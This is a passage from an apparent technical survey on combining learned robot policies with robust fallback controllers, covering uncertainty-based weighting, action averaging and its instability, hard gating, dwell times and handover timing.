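Most of these signals fluctuate from step to step, and a weight that follows every fluctuation would make the robot jerk between behaviours. A moving average over *k* steps reduces the noise but reacts late. If the signal jumps from *U*₀ to *U*₁, the average *j* steps later, for *j* up to *k*, is

$$\bar U_j = U_0 + \frac{j}{k}\,(U_1 - U_0).$$

Suppose the signal jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold is 0.3 and the average covers ten steps. The average first exceeds the threshold after six steps, or 0.12 seconds at fifty steps a second. A jump to 2.1 takes only two steps. The average also falls slowly when conditions return to normal, so the robot stays cautious for longer than it needs to.

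Another method is to wait for several alarms in a row before switching to the fallback. Rotman and colleagues waited for three consecutive novelty alarms. With a decision every four seconds, the third alarm comes about eight seconds after the first. On a robot that acts fifty times a second, it would come 0.04 seconds after the first. If false alarms occurred independently on 10% of steps, three in a row would begin at only one step in a thousand. GRAM's false alarms probably come in runs, so the same rule would remove fewer of them.

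A cumulative sum reacts quickly to large changes and eventually to small ones. It adds up how far a measurement *e* exceeds its normal average ν, after subtracting a small allowance κ at each step:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - \kappa).$$

With ν = 1, κ = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 5, the cumulative sum triggers the alarm after ten steps if *e* rises to 2, and after two steps if it rises to 6. The method still depends on a suitable measurement. In Mittag and colleagues' comparison, it had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance.

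How much a robot can smooth its uncertainty signal depends on how quickly it can fail. An object falls 30 cm in a quarter of a second, which is about twelve steps at fifty steps a second. A walking robot that averages the signal over sixteen steps could therefore be on the ground before a moderate rise in uncertainty has changed the weighting between robust and adaptive behaviour. A video player can wait several seconds because the delay only blurs a few pictures.

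## Can the actions of two controllers be averaged safely?

Averaging the actions of two reliable controllers often works, but it can also steer a robot between two safe routes into an obstacle, or combine two stable controllers into an unstable one. GRAM does not average actions, because it changes an input to a single network. Many other designs run two controllers side by side and mix their outputs:

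$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{learned}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{prior}}.$$

The learned policy supplies the adaptive behaviour. The robust behaviour comes from a prior controller, which engineers usually write by hand from a simple model of the system. If the learned policy outputs a speed of 0.8 m/s and the prior outputs 0.2 m/s, averaging them with α = 0.5 gives 0.5 m/s.

A person can take the place of the prior. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a demonstrator can intervene while a robot is working. The robot then executes a weighted average of the demonstrator's action and the policy's, and the policy trains on the result.

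### A weight based on prediction errors

*Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Verma and colleagues, 2019) mixes actions mainly to make training more reliable, because repeated runs of the same learning algorithm can produce very different policies. The paper proves that mixing multiplies this variance by α², so only 4% of it remains at α = 0.2, but mixing also biases the result towards the prior.

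They set the weight from the temporal-difference error, which measures how far off the last forecast of the return was. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return that the learning algorithm expects after taking action *a* in state *s*, the error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s,a),$$

where *r* is the reward that followed, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action. Suppose the forecast was 10, the reward was 1 and the discounted forecast for the remaining steps is now 7. The error is then −2. In terms of α, their rule is

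$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + k\left(1 - e^{-C|\delta|}\right)},$$

where *k* and *C* are constants that the engineer chooses. With *k* = 4 and *C* = 1, for example, an error of 0 gives α = 1, an error of 0.5 gives 0.39 and an error of 2 gives 0.22. However large the error, α stays above 0.2. The rule uses the error from the previous step, because the current one depends on a state that the system has not reached yet.

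Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, a car-following task built from road data, and a racing simulator. The best fixed weights were low, at about 0.2 for the cart and 0.17 for car-following. The variable weight also gave good, consistent policies on both tasks, and the best policy of all on the racing simulator. But each test used the same conditions as training, so the results do not show whether the weight falls when conditions change.

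The temporal-difference error also has drawbacks as an uncertainty signal at deployment. It needs a reward at every step, which a working robot often cannot measure. It can rise because an outcome was random rather than unfamiliar, and it rises only after the robot has acted.

### Multiplying two action distributions

Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2023, rejected the temporal-difference error as too noisy. They treat each controller's output as a Gaussian distribution over actions, with a mean μ and a variance σ². Multiplying the two distributions gives

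$$p(u) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(u-\mu_L)^2}{2\sigma_L^2} - \frac{(u-\mu_P)^2}{2\sigma_P^2}\right),$$

where *L* stands for the learned policy and *P* for the prior. The product is also Gaussian, so its mean is the action at which the exponent is largest. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

$$\frac{u-\mu_L}{\sigma_L^2} + \frac{u-\mu_P}{\sigma_P^2} = 0,$$

and solving for *u* gives

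$$u = \alpha\mu_L + (1-\alpha)\mu_P, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_P^2}.$$

The result is the average of the two means, each weighted by its precision, 1/σ², so the more certain controller has more influence. In the earlier example, the learned speed was 0.8 m/s and the prior speed was 0.2 m/s. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.5 and the learned policy's is 0.1, α is 0.96 and the mean speed is 0.78 m/s. If the learned policy's standard deviation rises to 1, α falls to 0.2 and the mean speed falls to 0.32 m/s.

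The learned distribution comes from an ensemble of ten policies. Its variance combines the spread of each policy's own actions with the disagreement among their means. For the prior, Rana and colleagues pass simulated sensor noise through the controller and measure how much its action varies. They also set a minimum standard deviation by hand, and this minimum usually determined the result, so the prior's certainty is mostly a constant that an engineer chooses. In the navigation task, where actions range from −1 to 1, training worked best with values between 0.5 and 1 and failed completely with values that were too low or above 1.

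In simulation, Rana and colleagues scored navigation from 0 to 1 based on success and how direct the route was. In an environment not used for training, the prior scored 0.27, the learned policy 0.78 and the combination 0.91. They then sent a wheeled robot along two routes through a real office. The learned policy alone collided on both. The prior finished in 274 and 277 seconds, and the combination in 135 and 117. In a reaching task with a real arm, the prior and the combination each succeeded 98.2% of the time, and the learned policy alone 78.6%. The combination also scored about a third higher than the prior on a measure of how freely the arm could move from its posture.

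In the same navigation task, training with Cheng and colleagues' rule improved on the prior by at most 42%, compared with 116% for Bayesian Controller Fusion. With their rule, the arm did not learn to improve on the prior.

One reason to average the two controllers' actions rather than switch between them is to keep the motion smooth. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021) argue in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots* that abrupt switching makes control jittery.

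The product can favour an unsafe action when both controllers are confident and disagree. Suppose a tree stands directly ahead. The learned policy steers left, at −1, and the prior steers right, at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The product has a mean of 0, which steers straight into the tree, and a standard deviation of only 0.07. It is narrower than either original distribution, even though both make steering straight ahead almost impossible. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that averaging opposing actions can be unsafe, and suggest using a distribution with several peaks instead.

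Whether averaging is safe depends on the shape of the set of safe actions. If every braking force between two limits is safe, any average of two safe forces is safe too. But when a car can steer around a tree on either side, the average of a safe left turn and a safe right turn can hit the tree. Shrinking both variances by the same factor would not help, because the mean of the product of the two controllers' action distributions depends only on the ratio of the variances, so the product would just become narrower around the same unsafe action.

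*PRISM* (2026), a later design, checks the combined result before acting. It multiplies the Gaussian from a learned action model by a planner's default Gaussian, but uses the product only to propose sequences of actions. A learned world model then predicts where each sequence leads, and the planner scores the sequence by the predicted outcome's distance from the goal. The planner can therefore reject a bad sequence, provided that the world model predicts the bad outcome and the samples include a better sequence.

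### Why the learned policy needs the weight as an input

Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (CHEQ), found a further problem. Both earlier designs train the policy on the mixed action as if the policy alone had chosen it, so the policy cannot learn to allow for the prior's contribution.

They demonstrate this with a cart that balances a pole and a deliberately bad prior, which always pushes the cart to the left. The learned policy and the prior each have a weight of 0.5. When the cart is still and the pole upright, the best combined force is zero. A policy trained on combined actions learns this and outputs zero. The system then adds half of the prior's push, the cart moves left and the pole falls. The policy keeps outputting the correct total force, so it never compensates for the prior.

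To produce a total force *u*\*, the learned policy must instead output

$$u_{\text{learned}} = \frac{u^* - (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{prior}}}{\alpha}.$$

If the prior's push is −1 and the desired total is 0, the learned policy's correct output is 1 at α = 0.5, but 4 at α = 0.2 and 0.25 at α = 0.8. With a fixed α, a policy can learn the correct output from the effects of its own actions, and in the experiment it did. When Cramer and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 to 1 during training, this policy failed too, because the same action had a different effect each time α changed. Only a policy that received α as an input succeeded.

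The changing weight caused another problem for the policy trained on combined actions. Early in training, when α was low, nearly all the executed actions came from the prior, so the learning algorithm had to estimate the value of the policy's own actions from data that hardly contained them. *BlenDAgger* also trains on mixed actions, but its policy is meant to work without the person eventually, so it should learn the total action.

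A policy that receives its weight α as an input can cancel a good prior as well as a bad one, by exaggerating its action whenever α is low. Limiting the size of its action prevents this. If actions must lie between −1 and 1, a policy with α = 0.2 can move the result by at most 0.2 in either direction.

CHEQ calculates the weight from five critics, which are networks that estimate the return of an action at a given α. The uncertainty signal *s* is the standard deviation of their estimates:

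$$\alpha = \begin{cases} 1 & s < 0.03 \\ 1 - 0.8\,\dfrac{s-0.03}{0.12} & 0.03 \le s \le 0.15 \\ 0.2 & s > 0.15 \end{cases}$$

For example, a signal of 0.09 gives α = 0.6 at the next step. The learned policy contributes a fifth of the action even at the highest uncertainty, so the prior never has full control. Cramer and colleagues chose the two thresholds from the signal's range in a single training run. Lowering the upper threshold led to slightly slower driving and fewer crashes.

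They also retrained the two earlier designs with the weight as an input. Cheng and colleagues' method then achieved a higher return, trained more steadily and crashed less. Bayesian Controller Fusion achieved about the same return as before with fewer crashes. It improved less, perhaps because it calculates a separate weight for each part of the action, such as steering and braking, while the retrained policy received only the average of these weights.

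Some designs do not scale down the prior. *Residual MPC* (2025) multiplies a learned torque by a constant and adds the result to the full torque of a model-based controller. Cramer and colleagues warn that a prior at full strength may counteract such a correction as if it were a disturbance.

### Handing over too late

The main test of CHEQ used a simulated racing car. The prior followed the centre line of the track at a target speed of at most 8 m/s, which is slow but safe. Cramer and colleagues trained ten policies per method on one track, then ran each on ten new tracks without further training.

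CHEQ completed 97% of these runs with one network update per training step and 95% with 20. The prior completed 100% but drove noticeably more slowly. The other learning methods, including those of Cheng and colleagues and Rana and colleagues, often failed on the new tracks. The version of CHEQ with 20 updates also learned more safely, leaving the track fewer than 20 times on average during 1.5 million training steps.

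The difference between three failures in 100 runs and none could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.25), and the paper's appendix mentions two failures for the other version, not five. The cause of the failures is more informative than their number. In the failed runs, CHEQ correctly detected that it was uncertain and handed control to the prior, but the prior could not get the car through safely.

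The prior had completed every track when it drove alone, but a handover could put it in a situation it would never have created itself, such as entering a bend at high speed. Cramer and colleagues reduced the prior's braking response by up to a factor of five at high speeds so that a handover would not cause violent braking. This may also have left the car needing more room to slow down. The remaining fifth of the learned action could also have contributed, but the experiment did not test this by letting the prior take over completely.

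A fallback's success rate alone is therefore a poor guide to its success after a handover. The office robot of Rana and colleagues moved at no more than 0.25 m/s, so its prior could take over almost anywhere and still stop in time. A racing car may already be moving too fast for that by the time the critics disagree. For safety, the weight must fall while the prior can still recover, but disagreement among critics does not measure how much time or room the prior needs.

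The same group later applied the method to a surface-polishing robot in *CHEQ-ing the Box* (2025). The method outperformed a policy without a prior in simulation and polished effectively on a real robot. The weight again shifted gradually from the prior to the learned policy, which kept exploration safe.

### Two stable controllers with an unstable average

In the racing failures, the prior received the car in a state it could not handle. Averaging can also fail when each controller would succeed from every possible state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, proved this for linear systems, in which the next state is

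$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t.$$

A linear controller chooses *u* = −*Kx*, so the state evolves as *x*ₜ₊₁ = *Mx*ₜ, where *M* = *A* − *BK* is the closed-loop matrix. The controller is stabilising if it brings the state to zero from any starting point, which happens when the spectral radius of *M* is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues, and it gives the long-run factor by which the state grows or shrinks per step. Averaging the actions of two linear controllers also averages their closed-loop matrices.

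Suppose the two matrices are

$$M_L = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The learned controller takes the state (*x*₁, *x*₂) to (4*x*₂, 0) and then to (0, 0). The prior takes it to (0, 4*x*₁) and then to (0, 0). Each controller therefore removes any error in two steps. Their average has the matrix

$$\alpha M_L + (1-\alpha)M_P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4\alpha \\ 4(1-\alpha) & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

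Applying this matrix twice multiplies both parts of the state by 16α(1 − α), so the spectral radius is

$$\rho = 4\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

It exceeds 1 when α(1 − α) is greater than 1/16, that is, for α between about 0.07 and 0.93. The table shows what happens to an error that starts at size 1.

| α | Spectral radius | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
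| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.2 | 38 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 1.6 | about 12,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 1,000,000 |

The learned controller moves the error from *x*₂ to *x*₁, amplifying it fourfold, and removes it on the next step. The prior moves the error from *x*₁ to *x*₂. When both are active, part of the error that one controller would have removed returns to the other variable, and it grows on each round trip.

Mixing in only a tenth of the other controller causes instability here. A weight that falls gradually from 1 to 0 has to pass through the unstable range. If it passes through within a few steps, the error grows only briefly, but a moderately high uncertainty signal could keep α near 0.5 for much longer.

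The theorem of Li and colleagues is more general. It covers systems with at least two state variables and as many independent actions as state variables. For any fixed α strictly between 0 and 1, and any linear controller except one that brings every state to zero in a single step, they prove that there is a second, stabilising controller whose average with the first is unstable. This cannot happen with one state variable, because the average of two numbers between −1 and 1 also lies between −1 and 1.

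The theorem does not show that such pairs are common. Li and colleagues choose the second controller to cause instability, whereas engineers would normally design both controllers for the same system and the same goal. The successful robot trials suggest that many pairs can be mixed. But the theorem does show that testing each controller separately, however thoroughly, cannot establish that their average is stable. Li and colleagues' remedy is to allow α only to decrease during operation, until either the stabilising controller has taken over or the state has settled.

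### When averaging is safe

A shared Lyapunov function is enough to make averaging safe in many systems. A Lyapunov function *V* assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. If a controller lowers *V* at every step, under mild conditions the state approaches the target. Suppose that both controllers lower the same *V*, that *V* is convex (bowl-shaped, with no dents), and that the next state depends linearly on the action. The average action then leads to the average of the two next states, *x*_L and *x*_P, and

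$$V\big(\alpha x_L + (1-\alpha)x_P\big) \le \alpha V(x_L) + (1-\alpha)V(x_P) < V(x).$$

This holds for every α, including one that changes at each step, so a bad uncertainty signal can worsen the system's performance but cannot make it unstable.

Replacing each 4 in the example with 0.9 makes both controllers shrink the squared length *x*₁² + *x*₂², which is then a shared Lyapunov function, so every average of the two is stable. The original matrices have no shared Lyapunov function, because it would have to fall at every step, and alternating between the two controllers at every step can multiply the error by 16 every two steps. Switching between controllers is therefore not automatically safer than averaging them.

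A shared Lyapunov function guarantees that a mixture of two nonlinear systems is stable if the function is convex, but not otherwise. *SOS-Convex Lyapunov Functions and Stability of Difference Inclusions* (2018) gives an example of two nonlinear systems that share a non-convex Lyapunov function and are unstable when mixed. For linear systems, any shared Lyapunov function is enough. In practice, a shared function is hard to find when one of the controllers is a neural network, because the function has to decrease in every state the robot might reach.

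Cheng and colleagues use a weaker condition, which requires a proof only for the prior. The mixed action can also be written as

$$u = u_{\text{prior}} + \alpha\,(u_{\text{learned}} - u_{\text{prior}}),$$

so the learned policy acts like a disturbance to the prior, scaled by α. A robust prior can tolerate a limited disturbance. Suppose, for example, that the prior halves the distance to the target at each step and that the difference between the two actions moves the state by at most 1. The mixture then satisfies

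$$|x_{t+1}| \le 0.5\,|x_t| + \alpha,$$

so the distance eventually settles at or below 2α. At α = 0.2, the system ends up within 0.4 of the target, and at α = 1 within 2. The theorem of Cheng and colleagues gives a similar region for more complicated systems. It shrinks when the prior is more robust, the model more accurate or α smaller. In their cart experiments, the pole and cart stayed within such a region throughout training, and the region became smaller as the learned policy's share fell.

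Li and colleagues object that the limit on the difference is unrealistic, since two controllers may behave completely differently when the state is far from the target. This objection is serious when the policy's uncertainty sets the weight, because a learned policy's action is most likely to be far from the prior's in conditions far from the training data. The limit may therefore fail exactly when the robot needs the guarantee. Li and colleagues also ask what is gained by combining controllers that must already be similar. This objection seems too strong, because small differences in action can add up to a much faster lap or lower fuel use.

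Another approach is to design a family of controllers in which any mixture of members is also a member. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) does this for traffic lights. Max-pressure control gives each phase of the lights a score, which is high when traffic is heavy on the roads it would release and light on the roads that traffic would enter. One version of the controller measures traffic by counting vehicles with roadside detectors, and another uses the travel times that connected cars report.

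Their method averages the scores instead of the actions. It rescales each controller's scores to run from 0 to 1, takes the weighted average for each phase and selects the phase with the highest average. Suppose the detector-based controller scores three phases at 1, 0.7 and 0, and the travel-time controller scores them at 0, 0.8 and 1. With equal weights, the averages are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5, so the lights show the second phase. Neither controller would have chosen this phase alone, but both score it fairly highly. It is also a real phase, whereas averaging the actions might produce something meaningless, such as a half-green light.

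Zhu and Tan prove that the long-run average number of vehicles in the network, including those waiting to enter it, stays finite for any weights. The weights may differ between intersections and change at every decision, as long as they do not depend on future information. The proof works because a weighted average of max-pressure scores is, up to a bounded error, another max-pressure score. The proof assumes that some signal plan could serve the traffic demand with capacity to spare, and that each controller's measure of traffic meets technical conditions. A learned policy sets the weights, so a badly trained one could increase delays but could not make the queues grow without limit.

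On a network of 45 intersections in Qinzhou, China, average delay was 15.6% lower than with the detector-based controller alone and 8.6% lower than with the travel-time controller alone. It was also about 7% lower than with the best fixed weight, so varying the weight helped. When Zhu and Tan moved the trained policy to another network without retraining, delay was only 2.4% higher than with a policy trained there. The guarantee has no direct equivalent for a walking robot, because its two gaits do not usually come with scores for a shared list of actions.

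## When is it better to switch, or to tell the policy how uncertain it is?

Switching completely from one behaviour to the other is better when a compromise between them would be dangerous, or when the policy has never trained on anything in between. Switching also needs a fallback that can still succeed from the state in which it takes over. Giving the policy an estimate of its uncertainty as an input can work better when training covers many levels of uncertainty, because the policy can then learn a suitable response to each.

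### A hard gate for a camera

In *PROOF*, Wang and colleagues gave a Go2 robot's policy two latent features. One comes from a depth camera that measures the terrain ahead, and the other comes from joint and motion sensors, which respond only to ground the robot is already touching. When the depth images become unreliable, for example because something covers the lens, a gate replaces the camera's feature with zeros and the robot walks without vision.

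One network learns both behaviours, as in GRAM. In simulation, a teacher policy first learns to walk with an exact height map of the ground. On ordinary terrain, the map's feature is zero in about 40% of training episodes, so the teacher also learns to walk without it. A student then learns to use depth images instead of the map. During training, its images are sometimes corrupted for 0.1 to 5 seconds, and in those periods it imitates the teacher walking without the map.

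The gate is a small classifier trained on the same bursts. Its score should be near 1 for clean images and near 0 for corrupted ones. One of the gate's inputs is the variance that the student predicts for its own estimate of the terrain feature.

Wang and colleagues considered multiplying the feature by a smoothed version of this score, which would have made the smoothed score a weight like GRAM's α. They rejected the idea because the policy had been trained only with the full feature or zero, not with anything in between. Their gate is therefore either open or closed. It closes when the score falls below 0.5 and reopens only when the score reaches 0.8.

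The table gives success rates in simulation under strong image corruption, with 100 episodes for each entry.

| Terrain | No blind training | Blind training, no gate | PROOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flat ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Upstairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Downstairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The policy in the middle column also lacks the variance estimate, so the table shows the joint effect of the estimate and the gate. That effect is largest on the upward stairs and slopes. The table does not include a smooth gate, so the case against one depends on the argument about training.

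Wang and colleagues tested six kinds of corruption on the real robot, on flat ground and stairs at three commanded speeds, with five trials of each combination. Seven of the 180 trials failed, all on stairs. Five of the seven involved motion blur, which cut the success rate to 0.6 at 0.5 m/s and 0.4 at 1 m/s. They produced the blur by blending each depth image with earlier ones, so the result probably still looks like a staircase, but with the edges in the wrong places. The corruptions used in training were blanked images, random noise and rectangular patches, which are much easier to recognise as faults.

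The gate was also less reliable on other unfamiliar corruptions. In simulation, it detected 97% of steps with the kinds of corruption used in training, but only 76% of steps with stripes or elliptical reflections. A corrupted step still almost always scored lower than a clean one (AUROC 0.995), so a closing threshold above 0.5 would probably have caught many of the missed steps with few extra false alarms.

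The predicted variance alone would have been a poor trigger for the gate. When the robot jumped over a gap, the edge of the gap left the camera's view, so the variance rose sharply in mid-air and fell again after landing, although nothing was wrong with the camera. A gate that closed whenever the variance was high would have removed the terrain information during an ordinary jump. The trained gate can use its other inputs to distinguish this case from corrupted images, and it wrongly signalled corruption on only 0.4% of steps during jumps and climbs with clean images.

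Such a mistake could still be serious, because the robot's blind fallback covers ordinary walking but not jumping. Wang and colleagues never hid the height map during training on gaps and high platforms, since a robot cannot prepare for an obstacle it has no information about.

### Does the objection apply to GRAM?

GRAM has the same gap in its training, because its policy receives shrunken latent features only at deployment. Its response to a half-sized feature may even lie outside the range of the two trained behaviours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small network sets how high the robot lifts its feet, in centimetres, from a single latent value *z*:

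$$h(z) = 5 + 15z - 20\max(0,\; z - 0.5).$$

The robot lifts its feet 5 cm at *z* = 0 and 10 cm at *z* = 1, and both heights may be exactly right. At *z* = 0.5, it lifts them 12.5 cm, higher than in either trained behaviour.

The objection is probably weaker for GRAM than for PROOF. In PROOF, halving the latent feature for a 20 cm step might produce something close to the feature for a 10 cm step, and the robot would then trip. GRAM's latent feature describes properties such as friction and load, and a moderate error in these is often less dangerous than an error in the position or height of a step. Shrinking the feature also seems to have done little harm on average in GRAM, since adding the weight slightly raised its score in the least familiar conditions.

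Those results do not show that a smooth weight is better than a hard gate, because the version of GRAM with a switch used two separate networks and so lost the benefits of joint training as well as the smooth weight. A fairer test would keep the trained network and round α to 0 or 1, which needs no retraining. Another remedy is to multiply the latent feature by random values of α during training, so that the policy also learns to act on shrunken features. This would address the objection for either robot but would require some extra training.

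### Chattering, hysteresis and dwell time

A switch with a single threshold can chatter, or flip rapidly back and forth, when the signal stays close to the threshold. PROOF's two thresholds reduce chatter. The table compares them with a single threshold of 0.5 on an invented sequence of scores.

| Score | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | open | open | closed | open | closed | open | open |
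| Two thresholds | open | open | closed | closed | closed | closed | open |

The gate changes four times with the single threshold and twice with the pair. Engineers call the paired version hysteresis, meaning that the threshold that applies depends on the gate's current position. But the robot may stay blind after its camera has recovered if the score settles between 0.5 and 0.8. Hysteresis also does not help against large swings. If the score alternates between 0.9 and 0.4, the gate still changes at every step.

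A minimum dwell time directly limits the rate of switching by requiring each controller to keep control for at least a set number of steps. Alternating at every step between the two controllers whose average was unstable can make the error about a million times larger in ten steps. If either controller keeps control for two steps, the error falls to zero.

The same reasoning gives a minimum dwell time for other pairs of controllers. Suppose that each controller, working alone, reduces the error so that after *k* steps

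$$\lVert x_k\rVert \le C\rho^{k}\,\lVert x_0\rVert,$$

where *C* allows for a temporary increase and ρ is below 1. A stay of *k* steps then multiplies the error by at most *C*ρᵏ. For the error to shrink with every stay, each stay must last longer than

$$k > \frac{\ln C}{\ln(1/\rho)}.$$

With *C* = 4 and ρ = 0.9, the minimum is 14 steps, or 0.28 seconds at fifty steps a second.

A robot that has just stepped onto ice may not be able to wait 0.28 seconds before becoming cautious. The rule can instead allow an immediate switch to the fallback and require a longer stay there. In the worst case, the error then grows fourfold under the adaptive controller and fourfold again when the fallback takes over. The fallback has to undo this 16-fold growth, and 27 steps are enough because 16 × 0.9²⁷ is about 0.93. However, every false alarm then causes about half a second of cautious behaviour.

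This guarantee assumes that each controller can recover from any state, which is not true of a walking robot, because it can fall.

### Telling the policy what it does not know

In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) gave a single policy a description of its uncertainty as an input. Their method, SIRSA, describes the possible contexts by a centre μ and a width σ for each property. For example, if the added mass is probably between 1 and 3 kg, the centre is 2 kg and the width is 1 kg.

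An ensemble of networks keeps this description up to date. Each network *f*ⱼ receives the current set and the recent history *h*, and predicts the true context. The mean and standard deviation of the predictions become the new set:

$$\mu' = \operatorname{mean}_j f_j(\mu,\sigma,h), \qquad \sigma' = \operatorname{std}_j f_j(\mu,\sigma,h).$$

As in dual control, the policy bases its actions on the state, the estimate μ and its uncertainty σ. But SIRSA does not deliberately act to reduce its uncertainty, and Xie and colleagues leave that to future work.

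Training makes the policy cautious about whatever remains uncertain. The program draws *N* contexts from the set, and a critic estimates the return *Q* of the proposed action in each. It then sorts the estimates from worst to best and trains the policy to maximise the average of the worst share κ:

$$J = \frac{1}{\kappa N}\sum_{i=1}^{\kappa N} Q\left(s,a,c_{[i]}\right).$$

With κ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as κ approaches zero it becomes the worst case. In the earlier robot example, the long stride earns 0.95 unloaded and 0.20 loaded, while the shuffle earns 0.80 and 0.70. If two of ten sampled contexts have the heavy load, the stride has the better average, 0.80 against 0.78. But over the worst five contexts the stride averages 0.65 and the shuffle 0.76, so with κ = 0.5 the robot learns to shuffle. If the recent history rules out a heavy load, all ten contexts are unloaded and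 the robot learns to stride.

A policy trained this way can be cautious about one property and precise about another. In one test, a robot arm has to put a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, and the farther one accepts every size. The arm does not know the peg's size or how far it will move in response to a command. It can work out how it responds to commands from a few movements, but it cannot learn the peg's size without trying a box. It should choose the farther box when the size is uncertain and still move accurately. GRAM's weight is a single number, so it would shrink the information about both properties together.

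The table shows the worst return among 50 contexts drawn from a test set, averaged over 20 such sets. The ± figures are standard errors over ten training runs. In the half-cheetah running task, the mass, friction and joint failures are uncertain.

| What the policy receives | Training aim | Half-cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated set (SIRSA) | Worst share | 4,146 ± 112 | 83.4 ± 4.5 |
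| Updated set | Average | 3,774 ± 318 | 73.7 ± 4.3 |
| Initial set only | Worst share | 3,806 ± 224 | 70.6 ± 3.6 |
| No set | Worst share | 2,272 ± 218 | 43.2 ± 5.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the policy any set, because without one it has to guard against the whole training range at all times. The evidence that SIRSA's cautious training helps is weaker. SIRSA outperforms the policy trained for the average on all four tasks in the study, but by less than twice the standard error on each.

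The comparison could be unfair to the policy without a set, because the initial set contains information about the test. Xie and colleagues therefore also tested half-cheetah with an initial set that covered the whole training range. SIRSA still scored highest, with 4,281, compared with 3,360 for the policy that kept the initial set and 1,516 for the one without a set. When the context changed every 50 steps, SIRSA scored 4,913, compared with 4,580 for a policy given the true context, so some caution was useful even compared with knowing the true context.

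All these tests drew their contexts from the training ranges, so they do not show how SIRSA behaves in out-of-distribution conditions, the main reason for having a weight. In such conditions the set may be wrong, and a set with an unusual centre or width is itself an unfamiliar input to the policy. A fixed formula for α at least guarantees that a rise in the signal moves the policy's input towards the robust feature, whereas a learned response to uncertainty has no such guarantee.

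An intermediate design gives the policy its level of caution, κ, as an input. Xie and colleagues compared SIRSA with an earlier method of this kind, which draws κ at random between 0 and 1 throughout training. An uncertainty signal could then set κ at deployment, much as it sets α in GRAM. This would answer the objection behind PROOF's hard gate, because the policy trains at every level of caution. However, the method has not yet matched SIRSA, and it scored 68.3 on the peg task even when it also received the initial set.

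### Handing over while the fallback can still succeed

As CHEQ's racing car showed, a reliable fallback can still fail when it takes over late. Suppose an ordinary car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), or 40 metres. In tests that start 50 metres from the obstacle, the fallback always succeeds. If it takes over at 30 metres and brakes just as hard, the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

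*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) has the clearest measurements of late handover. At every step, the wrapper chooses between a learned policy and a fallback using the return that the learned policy's critic forecasts from the current state, not an uncertainty signal. The learned policy acts if this forecast exceeds the best one so far by at least a fixed amount ν, or if a random draw allows it, which becomes steadily less likely during the episode. Otherwise the fallback acts.

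The guarantee holds because the program eventually stops choosing the learned policy. The program caps the forecast, and each time it chooses the learned policy based on the critic, the stored best forecast rises by at least ν. If the first forecast is −10, the maximum is 0 and ν is 0.5, this can happen at most 20 times. The program can also choose the learned policy by a random draw, but the probabilities of these draws have a finite sum, so with probability 1 those choices eventually stop too. From then on, only the fallback acts, so if it reaches the goal from every state, the combination does too.

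The guarantee does not cover how long this takes. Malaniya and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum that had to swing upright within 200 steps. The table shows how often the pendulum ended the episode upright as random draws assigned more of the steps to the learned policy. Each entry covers 100 trials.

| Minimum share planned for the learned policy | Goal reached, weak policy | Goal reached, strong policy |
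|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 35% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 72% | 100% |
| 70% | 12% | 92% |
| 95% | 2% | 84% |
| Learned policy alone | 0% | 77% |

The fallback alone succeeded in all 100 trials. In the lower rows the learned policy acts mostly at the beginning, and by the time the fallback has enough control, too few steps remain. The bound from the counting argument doesn't help here because, with the pendulum's ν of 0.0155, a first forecast of −100 would allow the critic rule to choose the learned policy more than 6,000 times.

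When the learned policy was strong, switching performed better than either controller alone. With a planned share of 10%, switching had an average return of −203, compared with −341 for the learned policy and −373 for the fallback. The pendulum still reached the goal every time. But the theorem requires a fallback that succeeds from every state, and it does not rule out collisions on the way to the goal.

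A better handover rule checks the fallback's prospects before each action. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, gave the robot a budget *d* for accumulated cost, such as contact with obstacles. Their method, SOOPER, lets the learned policy take action *a* in state *s* only if

$$\text{cost so far} + \gamma^{t}\, Q(s,a) < d.$$

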